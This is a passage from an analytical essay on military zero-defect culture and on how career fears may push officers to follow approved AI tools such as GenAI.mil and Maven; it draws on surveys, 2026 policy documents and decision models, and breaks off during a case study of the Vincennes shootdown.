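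Even so, Malmstrom is strong evidence that fear of imperfection can change behaviour. Dozens of officers who could have passed honestly risked a serious integrity charge to avoid a score in the nineties.

### Certifying the impossible

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College found a quieter form of dishonesty in their monograph "Lying to Ourselves" (2015). They started from a 2002 War College study, which found that higher headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in 256 available days. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything required of them before deployment.

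To find out what officers reported in these circumstances, Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of them, including captains at two training posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff officers and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most began by insisting that they had never made a false report, but after about 20 minutes officers began to give examples. One captain described squads in which the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member, so that everybody had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. Officers routinely signed for counselling sessions that had not taken place.

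The people who received the reports often knew they were false, but the reports still spared everyone from recording a failure. Pentagon staff officers said they did not trust the compliance data, and one admitted to submitting inaccurate figures in an earlier job.

Some of the officers' reasons for false reporting had nothing to do with promotion. They thought many of the requirements were pointless, or wanted their soldiers to get their leave on time. One captain altered a report about a bomb blast so that a possibly concussed lieutenant could stay with a platoon that would otherwise have had no leader. But officers also spoke of competition. One said he was the only commander to report 85 per cent truthfully, while every other company claimed to have finished. Another compared his peers to vultures waiting for somebody to tell the truth. *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary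 that borrows the monograph's title, links this competition to the post-war cuts of that period, when reporting less than 100 per cent might "destroy a career".

Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so we can't estimate a rate of false reporting from their discussions. The admissions are still credible, because officers gain nothing by confessing to lies and the admissions came from several ranks and posts. They also closely match what the War College heard in 1970. The discussions don't show whether reporting an honest 85 per cent would have harmed a career, and officers have few chances to find out if almost nobody reports an honest figure.

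### The complaint that generals are too safe

Other critics think the military removes too few officers for failure. In "A Failure in Generalship" (2007), Army Lieutenant Colonel Paul Yingling, who had served in Iraq, complained that a private who loses a rifle suffers greater consequences than a general who loses a war. The journalist Thomas Ricks made a similar argument in his book *The Generals* (2012). George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff during the Second World War, readily removed generals who failed in command, but Ricks argued that in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan the Army seldom removed one for being ineffective in combat.

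Both complaints can be true, because they concern different failures. A lost rifle or a missed question is easy to record and to attribute to one person, whereas many people share responsibility for a failing campaign, and a general can blame the strategy, the allies or the shortage of troops. Sailors in the 2014 study found the Navy too averse to risk, and half of them did not believe that senior leaders held themselves accountable. These views are consistent if the sailors believed that the Navy was strict with junior people and lenient with admirals, though Santicola thought them contradictory.

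Ricks also writes that several of the generals relieved in Marshall's Army later received another command, so relief did not always end a career. When it usually does, a superior may hesitate to remove a weak commander, and an officer has more reason to avoid any decision that might lead to relief. Critics of zero-defect culture and critics who think generals are too rarely removed could both welcome a system in which superiors remove people sooner and give them a second chance more often.

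High promotion rates are another reason to doubt that officers work under a zero-defect culture. If three-quarters of Marine captains make major, an error affects that promotion only if it pushes an officer into the bottom quarter. The Army has at times exceeded the guidelines for promotion to major and lieutenant colonel, and it is hard to believe that so many officers had never made a mistake. But a high promotion rate may mean only that few of their mistakes were on file.

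### Where the pressure is heaviest

The best-documented cases come from the nuclear forces. Independent reviewers reporting to the Department of Defense visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites and found leaders demanding "zero mistakes in every operational and administrative action", mainly to avoid outside criticism. The reviewers accepted that nuclear work needs very high standards, but objected to applying the same standard to paperwork because doing so took so much effort that it added to the risk in the mission.

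Their most telling example is the programme that checks whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons. The department had already dropped most of the programme's superfluous record-keeping requirements, but the reviewers found no commander who had told the unit to stop the extra work. Most commanders admitted that they kept it up, though they thought it useless, to protect themselves from inspectors.

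Evidence from nuclear units may not apply to an infantry battalion or a supply depot, because nuclear units face unusually intense inspection and one person's mistake could cause a whole wing or submarine to fail. The surveys also don't support a ranking of the services, because nobody has asked officers in all of them the same question about mistakes in the same year.

Whether an error ends a career depends on publicity as well as the size of the error. In 2007 a crew flew nuclear weapons from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale without authorisation, which ended the careers of several commanders. In 2008 the discovery that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear-related parts to Taiwan led a service secretary and a chief of staff to resign. Their seniority did not save their jobs after a public embarrassment, though it may protect a general in an unsuccessful war.

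The Malmstrom punishments show how much an officer's position can affect the penalty. Sixteen of the officers involved in misconduct received non-judicial punishment, with a reprimand and a loss of pay. Most of the rest received milder administrative action, and many of the lieutenants who had cheated got only a letter. Nine of their leaders lost their posts under command accountability, the norm that commanders answer for everything their units do. None of the nine had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force held that they should have known about it. The wing commander, whom the service had nominated for brigadier general, resigned and retired. Asked whether the nine officers' careers were over, Wilson said only that they had lost their commands and could continue to serve.

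### Beliefs, behaviour and promotions

The surveys leave little doubt that many officers believe a mistake could seriously damage their careers, but they don't establish what share of officers believe this. Malmstrom and the monograph by Wong and Gerras show officers acting on such beliefs, in one case at serious risk to themselves. Neither shows how selection boards treat honest errors.

To find out whether one honest mistake hurts an officer's chances of promotion, researchers would have to compare the promotion rates of officers with similar records, some of whom had such a mistake on file. None of the critics, survey researchers or investigators did this. The comparison would be difficult because a mistake often lowers an officer's later ratings too, so researchers who controlled for those ratings would miss part of the harm. They would also need files and promotion board results that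 the services keep confidential.

Without such a study, we can't rule out that boards are more forgiving than officers think. Officers would have trouble finding this out, because they see colleagues lose commands but rarely learn that someone made colonel with an old mistake on file. An officer who overestimates the danger will be just as cautious as one who correctly judges it to be high.

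## How strongly are officers pushed to use approved AI?

Officers who think one mistake could lose them a promotion have reason to notice what their superiors want. Since December 2025, Hegseth has told the whole department that he wants people to use AI. Most of the pressure falls on organisations, through budgets, rankings and deadlines. Individual officers are expected to use the tools, but the department's published AI strategy doesn't require them to accept a tool's answer.

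### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued that strategy on 9 January as a six-page memorandum in which Hegseth directs the department to become an "AI-first" force. He addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the heads of defence agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands, which run military operations. He gives no orders directly to captains or majors, but several clauses change what a general is likely to want from them.

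One of these is a promise to reward "AI-first re-conceptions of legacy approaches". A battalion staff that rebuilt its supply planning around a chatbot might qualify, but Hegseth doesn't specify what the reward would be, or whether it would go to a person, a unit or a programme.

The provisions on measurement are more definite. Hegseth wants leaders to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". He orders the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI effort, to devise metrics for how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help the mission. Officials will rely mainly on those metrics to decide which capabilities to fund and which to drop. The office also ranks a wider set of AI projects by speed and impact, and the deputy secretary gets a monthly progress report.

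A programme manager whose budget depends on usage will want units to log in. A usage metric therefore puts pressure on officers who decline to use a tool, such as the logistics officer who worked out the fuel by hand. It puts very little on officers who override the tool, such as the captain who rejected the recommended river crossing, because they still count as users. That would change if the office also counted how often people accept recommendations, which Hegseth does not ask for.

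The most concrete penalty in the strategy concerns exercises. If an exercise or experiment does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities, the department's director of cost assessment and program evaluation will review it for "resourcing adjustment". Hegseth does not define "meaningfully", and a review need not end in a cut. But a brigade commander might sensibly want the staff to spend a week working from paper maps, because an enemy could jam the network. The commander may then have to defend the exercise's budget, and could avoid that by putting AI on every screen instead.

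Hegseth also makes it harder to refuse AI projects than to approve them. An official who denies the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. These rules mostly affect data, security and testing staff, not officers deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

The best-known sentence in the strategy asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, though Hegseth does not define it. He is comparing risks to the whole department in a race with rival powers, and he concludes that it should field AI quickly. It doesn't follow that a captain with a fresh scouting report should send trucks onto soft ground,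 because spending ten minutes checking a system's answer is a different kind of delay from waiting a year to field the system.

An officer might nevertheless take the sentence as a hint about which errors superiors will forgive. Hegseth writes of the strategy's flagship projects that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". Critics of zero-defect culture have asked for that attitude since at least 1970. But he applies it to people who fail while advancing AI, and gives no similar assurance to someone who wrongly holds back a tool.

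Towards the end of the memorandum, Hegseth says that his expectations must become "AI fitness standards" for the force. Almost all of these expectations are for organisations. They include fielding new AI models within 30 days of public release, removing obstacles, using AI in planning, and buying software with replaceable parts. Although the phrase suggests a test that each officer must pass, like the physical one, the memorandum contains no individual test or pass mark, and no consequence for an officer who falls short.

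It also does not mention evaluation reports, promotion, command selection or unit inspections. Neither the strategy nor the department's launch announcement for its chatbot portal makes AI use a scored item in any of them, though an individual service could have its own rule. AI use can also affect a career without being scored. A rater can write that a captain "led the battalion's adoption of AI", and board members who know the secretary's priorities may take it as praise.

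### GenAI.mil

The GenAI.mil portal is the approved tool most officers are likely to encounter. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), it opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Service members, civilian employees and contractors may use it for sensitive but unclassified material, and the department offers employees free training. The announcement also promotes the model's link to Google Search as a way to keep answers reliable and reduce fabrication.

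Hegseth introduced the portal in an email to the entire workforce, quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. "I expect every member of the department to log in," he wrote, adding that people should work AI into their daily routine immediately. This is the closest he came to a personal order, and it concerns use. In the quoted text, he doesn't threaten those who ignore it or ask anyone to defer to the chatbot.

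Many personnel ignored Hegseth's instruction to log in to GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports the latest figures, which James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave at a conference on 22 September 2026. He estimated that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about 500,000 of them almost every day. By that count, 1.3 million people, or 43 per cent of the workforce, had not used it once in the nine months since the instruction, and only one person in six used it almost daily. The number of non-users would presumably be smaller if superiors were routinely punishing people for staying away.

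A second official figure conflicts with Mazol's. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that number to a top department official in the same week of September. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than it has ever had in total, so either the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong. Either figure would still be a steep rise from the roughly 80,000 people who, according to Mazol, were using generative AI in the department when the administration took office. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave 1.5 million users for GenAI.mil in June. None of these totals is broken down into officers, sergeants, civilians and contractors.

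Much of the work is routine. Harper says the portal provides commercial tools for back-office functions and other tasks, and Hale gives the example of writing reports for Congress. An officer who writes such a report without the chatbot has technically deviated, but that seems unlikely to damage a career. The case for career protection matters more when people could die or a mission could fail.

The choice of models complicates that case. In late August the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which Lopez presents as a chance to get a second and third opinion. If the three models give different answers about a supply plan, an officer cannot follow them all. An officer who has already settled on a plan could also keep asking until one model gives an answer that supports it, then cite that model if the plan fails.

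### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is much closer to combat. It combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence, troop records and supply data, and uses computer vision to pick out objects in the images. Staffs use it to follow a battle and find targets faster. According to Mazol, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

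At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in the campaign's 38 days. That averages about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Stanley did not say how many of them the software had found or recommended, or how often people had rejected a recommendation.

The pace alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without looking. If one analyst spent an hour checking each target, 342 targets a day would take 342 hours of work, which about 43 analysts on eight-hour shifts could do. Judging how much freedom the analysts had would require knowing how many there were, what evidence they saw besides Maven's, and what happened when one rejected a target. Analysts may also find it hard to ask for more time at a headquarters that celebrates the number of targets.

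Officers also have fewer alternatives to Maven than they used to. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. An officer who distrusted one of those older systems could perhaps have checked it against another. If those systems are gone, an officer who declines to use Maven may have to do the work by hand, more slowly and with less information. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it an established place in the budget.

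The Marine Corps' instructions show how adoption reaches lower ranks. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, from 1 October 2026, organisations at every level must provide Maven accounts to authorised personnel on the networks they may use. Each command must also name someone to lead the implementation. The order gives a more senior officer a reason to ask why a lieutenant isn't using their account. But as Vincent describes it, the order doesn't require the lieutenant to log in or act on what the system shows.

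### When approval ends

A tool can lose its approval for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its answers. Claude, a family of models from Anthropic, was part of Maven at the start of 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

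What followed was confusing for anyone trying to work out which tools were allowed:

- On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) adds that Hegseth, who declared the company a supply-chain risk, set a six-month period for handing its work to another provider.
- In early March the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported.
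- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

Officers meanwhile kept using Claude during the campaign in Iran. McNamee, citing The Washington Post's sources, wrote that it was still part of Maven, which was ranking targets there in real time, and that the military would keep it until a replacement was ready. The Air Force Research Laboratory set its contractors a removal deadline of 1 September, earlier than the Pentagon's own, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

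The department planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but missed that date because so many of its systems contained it, according to BBC reporting relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

The courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in California ruled against it, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026,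 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

A major who built a good routine around sorting intelligence reports with Claude in January would have been deviating by following it in October, even if the major had carefully compared the replacement model with Claude and found the replacement worse. For the months between, an investigator would have to establish which deadline applied to the major's office and whether the replacement had arrived. A judge might later find the ban unlawful, but an officer could hardly predict that, and a superior could still object that the major ignored an order in force at the time.

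The department changed the model behind some of Maven's analysis but kept the name, so even officers who only opened Maven could no longer rely on what they had learned about where the old model tended to go wrong. Officers need experience of a tool's errors to know when to override it. Hegseth wants to field new models within 30 days of their release, which would regularly make that experience out of date.

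### Rules that leave the decision with people

The department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, was reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that a person has selected. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the department develops and fields them, and users of either kind must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

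The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, and it does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate. Critics also object that it covers weapons but not decision-support systems. Maven can help find a building, identify it as a military target and move it up a list, but a separate weapon destroys it. The directive's requirements may apply to that weapon, but not to the software that led the staff to choose the building.

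Defenders of this division can argue that decision support needs no such rule, because a person still decides and is bound by the law of war. This is a good argument when the person has the time, information and freedom to reject a recommendation. But if an analyst has two minutes and sees only what Maven displays, the analyst's approval adds little, even though the decision is formally human. The directive sets no minimum for the time or information an analyst must have.

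The department's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do cover decision support. They require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for how they use AI, in combat or in an office. It is less clear how much influence those principles still have. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with his memorandum, under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism". His public text does not mention the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, so it neither repeals nor reaffirms them.

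Some of the people closest to these systems have urged restraint. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who first led Project Maven, the origin of the present system, sympathized with Anthropic's position in February 2026 and said that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Stanley, who had praised Maven's results in Iran as "magic on the battlefield", told the September conference that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me". He worried mainly about a shortage of computing power and wanted the department to match models to tasks more deliberately.

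Both men were talking about which systems the department should field and where. An officer who doubts a recommendation needs a different kind of support, from a superior who will accept a reasoned refusal even if it turns out badly. The directive and the 2020 principles make officers responsible for their judgment, but neither includes a promise to protect an officer who uses that judgment to overrule the software.

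## Why might following an approved tool be the safe career choice?

Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that approved software can protect a commander from blame. He writes that commanders who err while relying on their own expertise or intuition "may be judged negligent or reckless", while those who followed an AI recommendation can argue that they used "the most advanced tool available". He mentions Maven as one of the systems that raise the risk of AI shielding commanders from personal accountability.

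Hay claims only that commanders can make this argument, and he gives no case of an officer who escaped blame by making it. He also conflates two explanations. He suggests that some commanders shift responsibility to the machine without noticing because its confident output sounds authoritative, which is automation bias. The other explanation is career protection, which matters most to an officer who doubts the software and follows it anyway. Economists and psychologists were studying that kind of behaviour long before military headquarters used AI.

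### Failing conventionally

Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that an investor who ignores the crowd and buys for the long term attracts the most criticism where committees, boards or banks manage the money. Success only confirms the general belief that the investor is rash, and an investor who fails in the short run will get little mercy. Keynes concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

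His remark holds only if the committee cannot or will not assess the investor's reasoning, and so falls back on whether the decision was normal, and if it judges before the long-term results are in. A promotion board is somewhat like such a committee because its members read short summaries of decisions they did not see. A battalion commander who knows the ground and the captain is much less like one.

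Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a model in which managers copy one another's investments and ignore what they know themselves. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has private information that is useful only if the manager is able, and neither knows whether they are able. Employers later judge the managers' ability from both decisions and the result. Because the managers care only about that judgment, the second may rationally copy the first against their own information, even though this is wasteful for everyone else.

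In the original model, copying protects a manager's reputation because able managers tend to be fooled by the same misleading evidence. A shared error therefore looks like bad luck, while a solitary one looks like incompetence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that herding doesn't generally need this assumption. Suppose a project starts with a 55 per cent chance of success. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets equally strong bad news, which cancels the good news and brings the chance back to 55 per cent. If success would earn $1 million and failure would lose $2 million, the second manager should decline. But success is still more likely than failure, so a manager who wants to be seen as right will invest.

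The software can take the place of the first manager. If a captain's superior trusts the software, the captain will look competent by agreeing with it and may look incompetent by disagreeing and being wrong. But unlike the second manager, the captain at the river can show the superior the scouting report. The model therefore fits best when an officer's reasons are hard to document, such as a feeling that a village is too quiet. It also assumes that employers see successes as well as failures. In the Army, an uneventful delivery leaves little trace, so an officer will struggle to build a reputation by overriding the software correctly.

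Career concerns can also discourage herding. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* analyses careerist decision-makers who contradict other people's recommendations too often, and who sometimes refuse advice that has no downside for them. A colonel might overrule Maven to build a reputation for independent judgment. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. That would make the most admired majors the most likely to deviate. But they also have the most to lose from a blemish when several promotion boards lie ahead, so their behaviour is hard to predict from theory alone.

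### Knowingly choosing second best

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said at least half of theirs were defensive.

In one of their examples, which closely resembles Hay's argument, a manager who has already decided what to do hires a consulting firm so that it can take the blame if the decision fails. An officer could blame approved software in the same way, without having to pay for it.

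Managers whose teams responded to errors by looking for a culprit reported more defensive decisions. This is a correlation, and all the factors in the survey together explained only about 13 per cent of the variation between managers. A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when the team made people afraid to admit mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team. If the same holds in the Army, a captain's immediate superior could offset much of the effect of a wider zero-defect culture.

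The German survey is weaker evidence about fear for one's career. Of the examples managers gave, 35 per cent concerned avoiding conflict, mostly with peers or subordinates, and 19 per cent concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague whom he expected to damage the team, to avoid a confrontation. People can evidently choose the second-best option without thinking about promotion. The survey also relied on superiors to forward the invitation, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it.

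### A rule for when to deviate

Suppose the captain and the software disagree about which of two crossings the trucks can use, and exactly one of them is right. The captain thinks she is right with probability q. If she deviates and is wrong, the harm to her career is C. If she follows the software and it is wrong, the harm is c. If she deviates and is right, she earns a reward r. If she follows the software and it is right, her career is unaffected.

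By deviating, she has a chance q of gaining r and a chance 1 − q of losing C. By following, she has a chance q of losing c. Deviating is better for her career when

qr − (1 − q)C > −qc

which rearranges to

q > C / (C + c + r)

Suppose a captain faces a career penalty of 10 for wrongly deviating from the software and 2 for wrongly following it, with no reward for a correct deviation. To minimise her expected penalty, she should deviate only if she is more than 83 per cent sure of her own view (10/12). If she is 80 per cent sure, she will still follow the software, because deviating has an expected penalty of 2 (a 20 per cent chance of losing 10) and following has one of 1.6 (an 80 per cent chance of losing 2). In 100 such disagreements, if her confidence is accurate, she will send the trucks to the wrong crossing about 80 times, compared with about 20 if she trusted her own judgement.

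The penalties in the table are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | C | c | r | Confidence needed to deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties, no reward | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong deviation costs five times as much | 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| The same, with a small reward for being right | 10 | 2 | 1 | 77% |
| The same, but being right annoys a superior | 10 | 2 | −1 | 91% |
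| Nobody is ever blamed for following | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the penalties and rewards. Doubling them all leaves it unchanged, so a generally harsh service doesn't push officers towards the software unless it is harsher on those who deviate. Even a small reward, anything above 0.5, would change the choice of the captain who is 80 per cent sure. Keynes's remark, taken literally, describes a worse case, in which succeeding unconventionally hurts a reputation more than failing conventionally. Then r is a bigger loss than c, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and no amount of certainty makes deviation worthwhile.

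McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derived a threshold of the same form, without the reward, for people such as judges deciding on bail. In their model, each kind of error carries an ordinary penalty, plus an extra one if the person went against the algorithm's recommendation. In the river example, if the captain loses 2 points for choosing the wrong crossing whoever recommended it, the other 8 of the 10 points are the extra penalty for overruling the software. Hay's argument depends on that extra penalty being real, or on officers believing it is.

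McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that audits or a public backlash might make wrongly overriding a recommendation riskier than wrongly accepting it. They also give an explanation that doesn't depend on institutions. People tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, and they may measure losses relative to the recommendation. An officer might therefore dread a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance even if every superior would treat the two alike.

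Some burdens come with every deviation, right or wrong, such as having to write a justification or get a superior's signature. If this burden on the captain is 1 and the other figures stay at 10, 2 and 0, the threshold rises from 83 to 92 per cent. If it is more than 2, she will follow the software even when she is certain it is wrong, because the paperwork would be worse for her than the error.

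People with no fear for their careers can also defer to a tool to avoid effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people who rationally accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because solving the problem themselves takes work. The accuracy gap they will accept depends on the effort divided by the stakes. If the effort is 1 and a right answer is worth 10 more than a wrong one, a person needs to be more than ten percentage points more accurate than the AI to justify solving the problem. Raising the stakes to 100 shrinks that margin to one point. In the career model, raising both penalties tenfold does not change the decision. If officers keep following software they doubt when a great deal depends on the decision, effort is therefore a less likely explanation than blame.

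### Where the argument weakens

Military accountability may not allow the excuse that Hay describes. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), notes that under Navy Regulations a captain who is asleep when her ship has a negligent collision can still lose her command. He calls trusting an algorithm without question a failure of command, and compares it to ordering artillery fire on an unverified report. If boards and investigators agreed, c would be as large as C, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent captain would trust her own judgment. Hay also wants leaders to take responsibility for their decisions, and says that AI magnifies that responsibility.

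However, Filler is describing how commanders ought to answer for their tools, and he warns that some will trade their judgment for "procedural cover". They would have no reason to do that if they expected that cover to fail. This norm of accountability also applies most clearly to commanders. A staff lieutenant who relays Maven's recommendation doesn't answer for the whole unit, and could lose less by following it than by rejecting it.

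Records could increase the penalties for either accepting or rejecting a tool's recommendation. Filler argues that AI can sharpen accountability by logging the information people considered and the options they rejected. Such a log might show that the captain accepted a recommendation in four seconds without opening the scouting report, but it would show just as clearly if she had rejected one.

A second objection is that deference to the tool may be justified. In the formula, q is the captain's confidence after accounting for the software's record, and a good record should lower it a great deal. Suppose the software picks the right crossing 90 per cent of the time and her scouts 70 per cent. If their errors are independent and neither crossing looked better beforehand, the chance that her scouts are right when they disagree with the software is only 21 per cent. She should then follow the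 software even if her career is not at risk.

The captain's scouts would have to be right 90 per cent of the time to give her even odds against the software. With penalties of 10 and 2, deviating would be safe for her career only if they were right nearly 98 per cent of the time. Fear for her career therefore changes her decision only when her evidence is between 90 and 98 per cent reliable. Below that range, she would follow the software even without that fear.

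Michael Santoro, a management professor, goes further in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, arguing that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm in combat. His example is a white van that may or may not be carrying explosives. He asks why one stressed operator should do better in a situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data. He would have people set the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is failing. This is a strong argument against overriding on instinct, but Santoro is considering an operator who has no more information than the system, whereas the captain has a report that the software lacks.

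The kind of tool also affects how far a good record justifies deference. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* accepts a validated record as grounds for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can check its answers and retrain it. Language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning are harder to check. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war is rare and unpredictable, so success in commercial settings may be a poor guide to performance in combat. The campaign against Iran has since given Maven a combat record, but only against one opponent, and that record doesn't carry over to any new model inside Maven.

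The formula also leaves out everything the captain cares about besides her career. Suppose that sending the trucks to the wrong crossing costs her a further amount M in her own eyes, whoever chose it, because soldiers may get hurt or the supplies may arrive late. With no reward for deviating, the threshold becomes

q > (C + M) / (C + c + 2M)

If M is 2, equal to the smaller career penalty, the threshold drops from 83 to 75 per cent, and the captain who is 80 per cent sure deviates. If M is 10, the threshold drops to 63 per cent. An officer who cares much more about the mission than about promotion will act almost as if the penalties were equal.

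Fear can also matter in serious cases. An error that kills people brings the most searching investigation, so C may rise along with M. But the pull towards the software is probably strongest where a mistake would look bad and do little harm, as with a readiness forecast or a staff estimate. This fits what officers told Wong and Gerras about false training reports, many of which concerned requirements the officers thought pointless.

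### Before and after endorsement

The same fear can keep officers from using a tool before the institution approves it and from refusing it afterward. Before approval, an officer who relies on the tool and fails has gambled on an unproven product, while one who fails using the standard method has done what everyone does. After approval, using the tool can become the standard choice and rejecting it the gamble.

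Suppose the standard method supports the captain's own view of the crossing, and the penalties are again 10 and 2. Before approval, the larger penalty falls on errors made by following the software, so she will accept its answer only if she is more than 83 per cent sure that it is right. After approval, the larger penalty falls on errors made by rejecting the software, so she will reject its answer only if she is more than 83 per cent sure that it is wrong. If she is between 17 and 83 per cent sure that the software is right, she will reject its answer the day before approval and accept it the day after, although neither the software nor her opinion of it has changed.

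Civilian research supports both halves of this pattern, though not the switch itself. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe public officials who avoid useful decisions, or do nothing, because they fear personal losses. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer stress that defensive people are not simply averse to risk. They write that before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors bought assets they thought were overpriced because everyone else was buying, which exposed their firms to greater danger.

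Caution about a new tool can do as much harm as deference to an old one. Filler argues that a commander accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of moral safety by keeping to a slower, less discriminating human process when a well-constrained AI option would reduce civilian harm. A commander could make the same choice to protect their career.

Official approval may matter less to captains than the views of the two superiors who write their evaluation reports, because captains depend more directly on them. Hegseth's own call to use GenAI.mil left many people unmoved. If a captain's superiors distrust Maven, a captain who makes an error by following it may face the same penalties as for using an unapproved tool, whatever the secretary of war has said about it.

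## What happened to officers after approved combat systems were involved in fatal errors?

Accidents with older automated systems provide a rough test of whether wrongly overruling software hurts an officer's career more than wrongly following it. Investigators can often reconstruct what the equipment displayed and what the crew did, but it is harder to find out what happened to the officers afterward. Four American cases are documented well enough to compare. People died in three of them, and in the fourth, two aviators ejected just before a missile from their own side hit their jet.

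### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers and displays so that a crew can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Captain Will Rogers and his crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and flew towards the ship.

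In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recording tapes. According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing steadily at about 380 knots inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew told Rogers it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed.

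The mistake about the type of aircraft probably began when an identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, his equipment kept reading signals from around the airfield, where it probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. He reported the aircraft as an F-14. Another sailor then began calling out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts thought that under stress he might have unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

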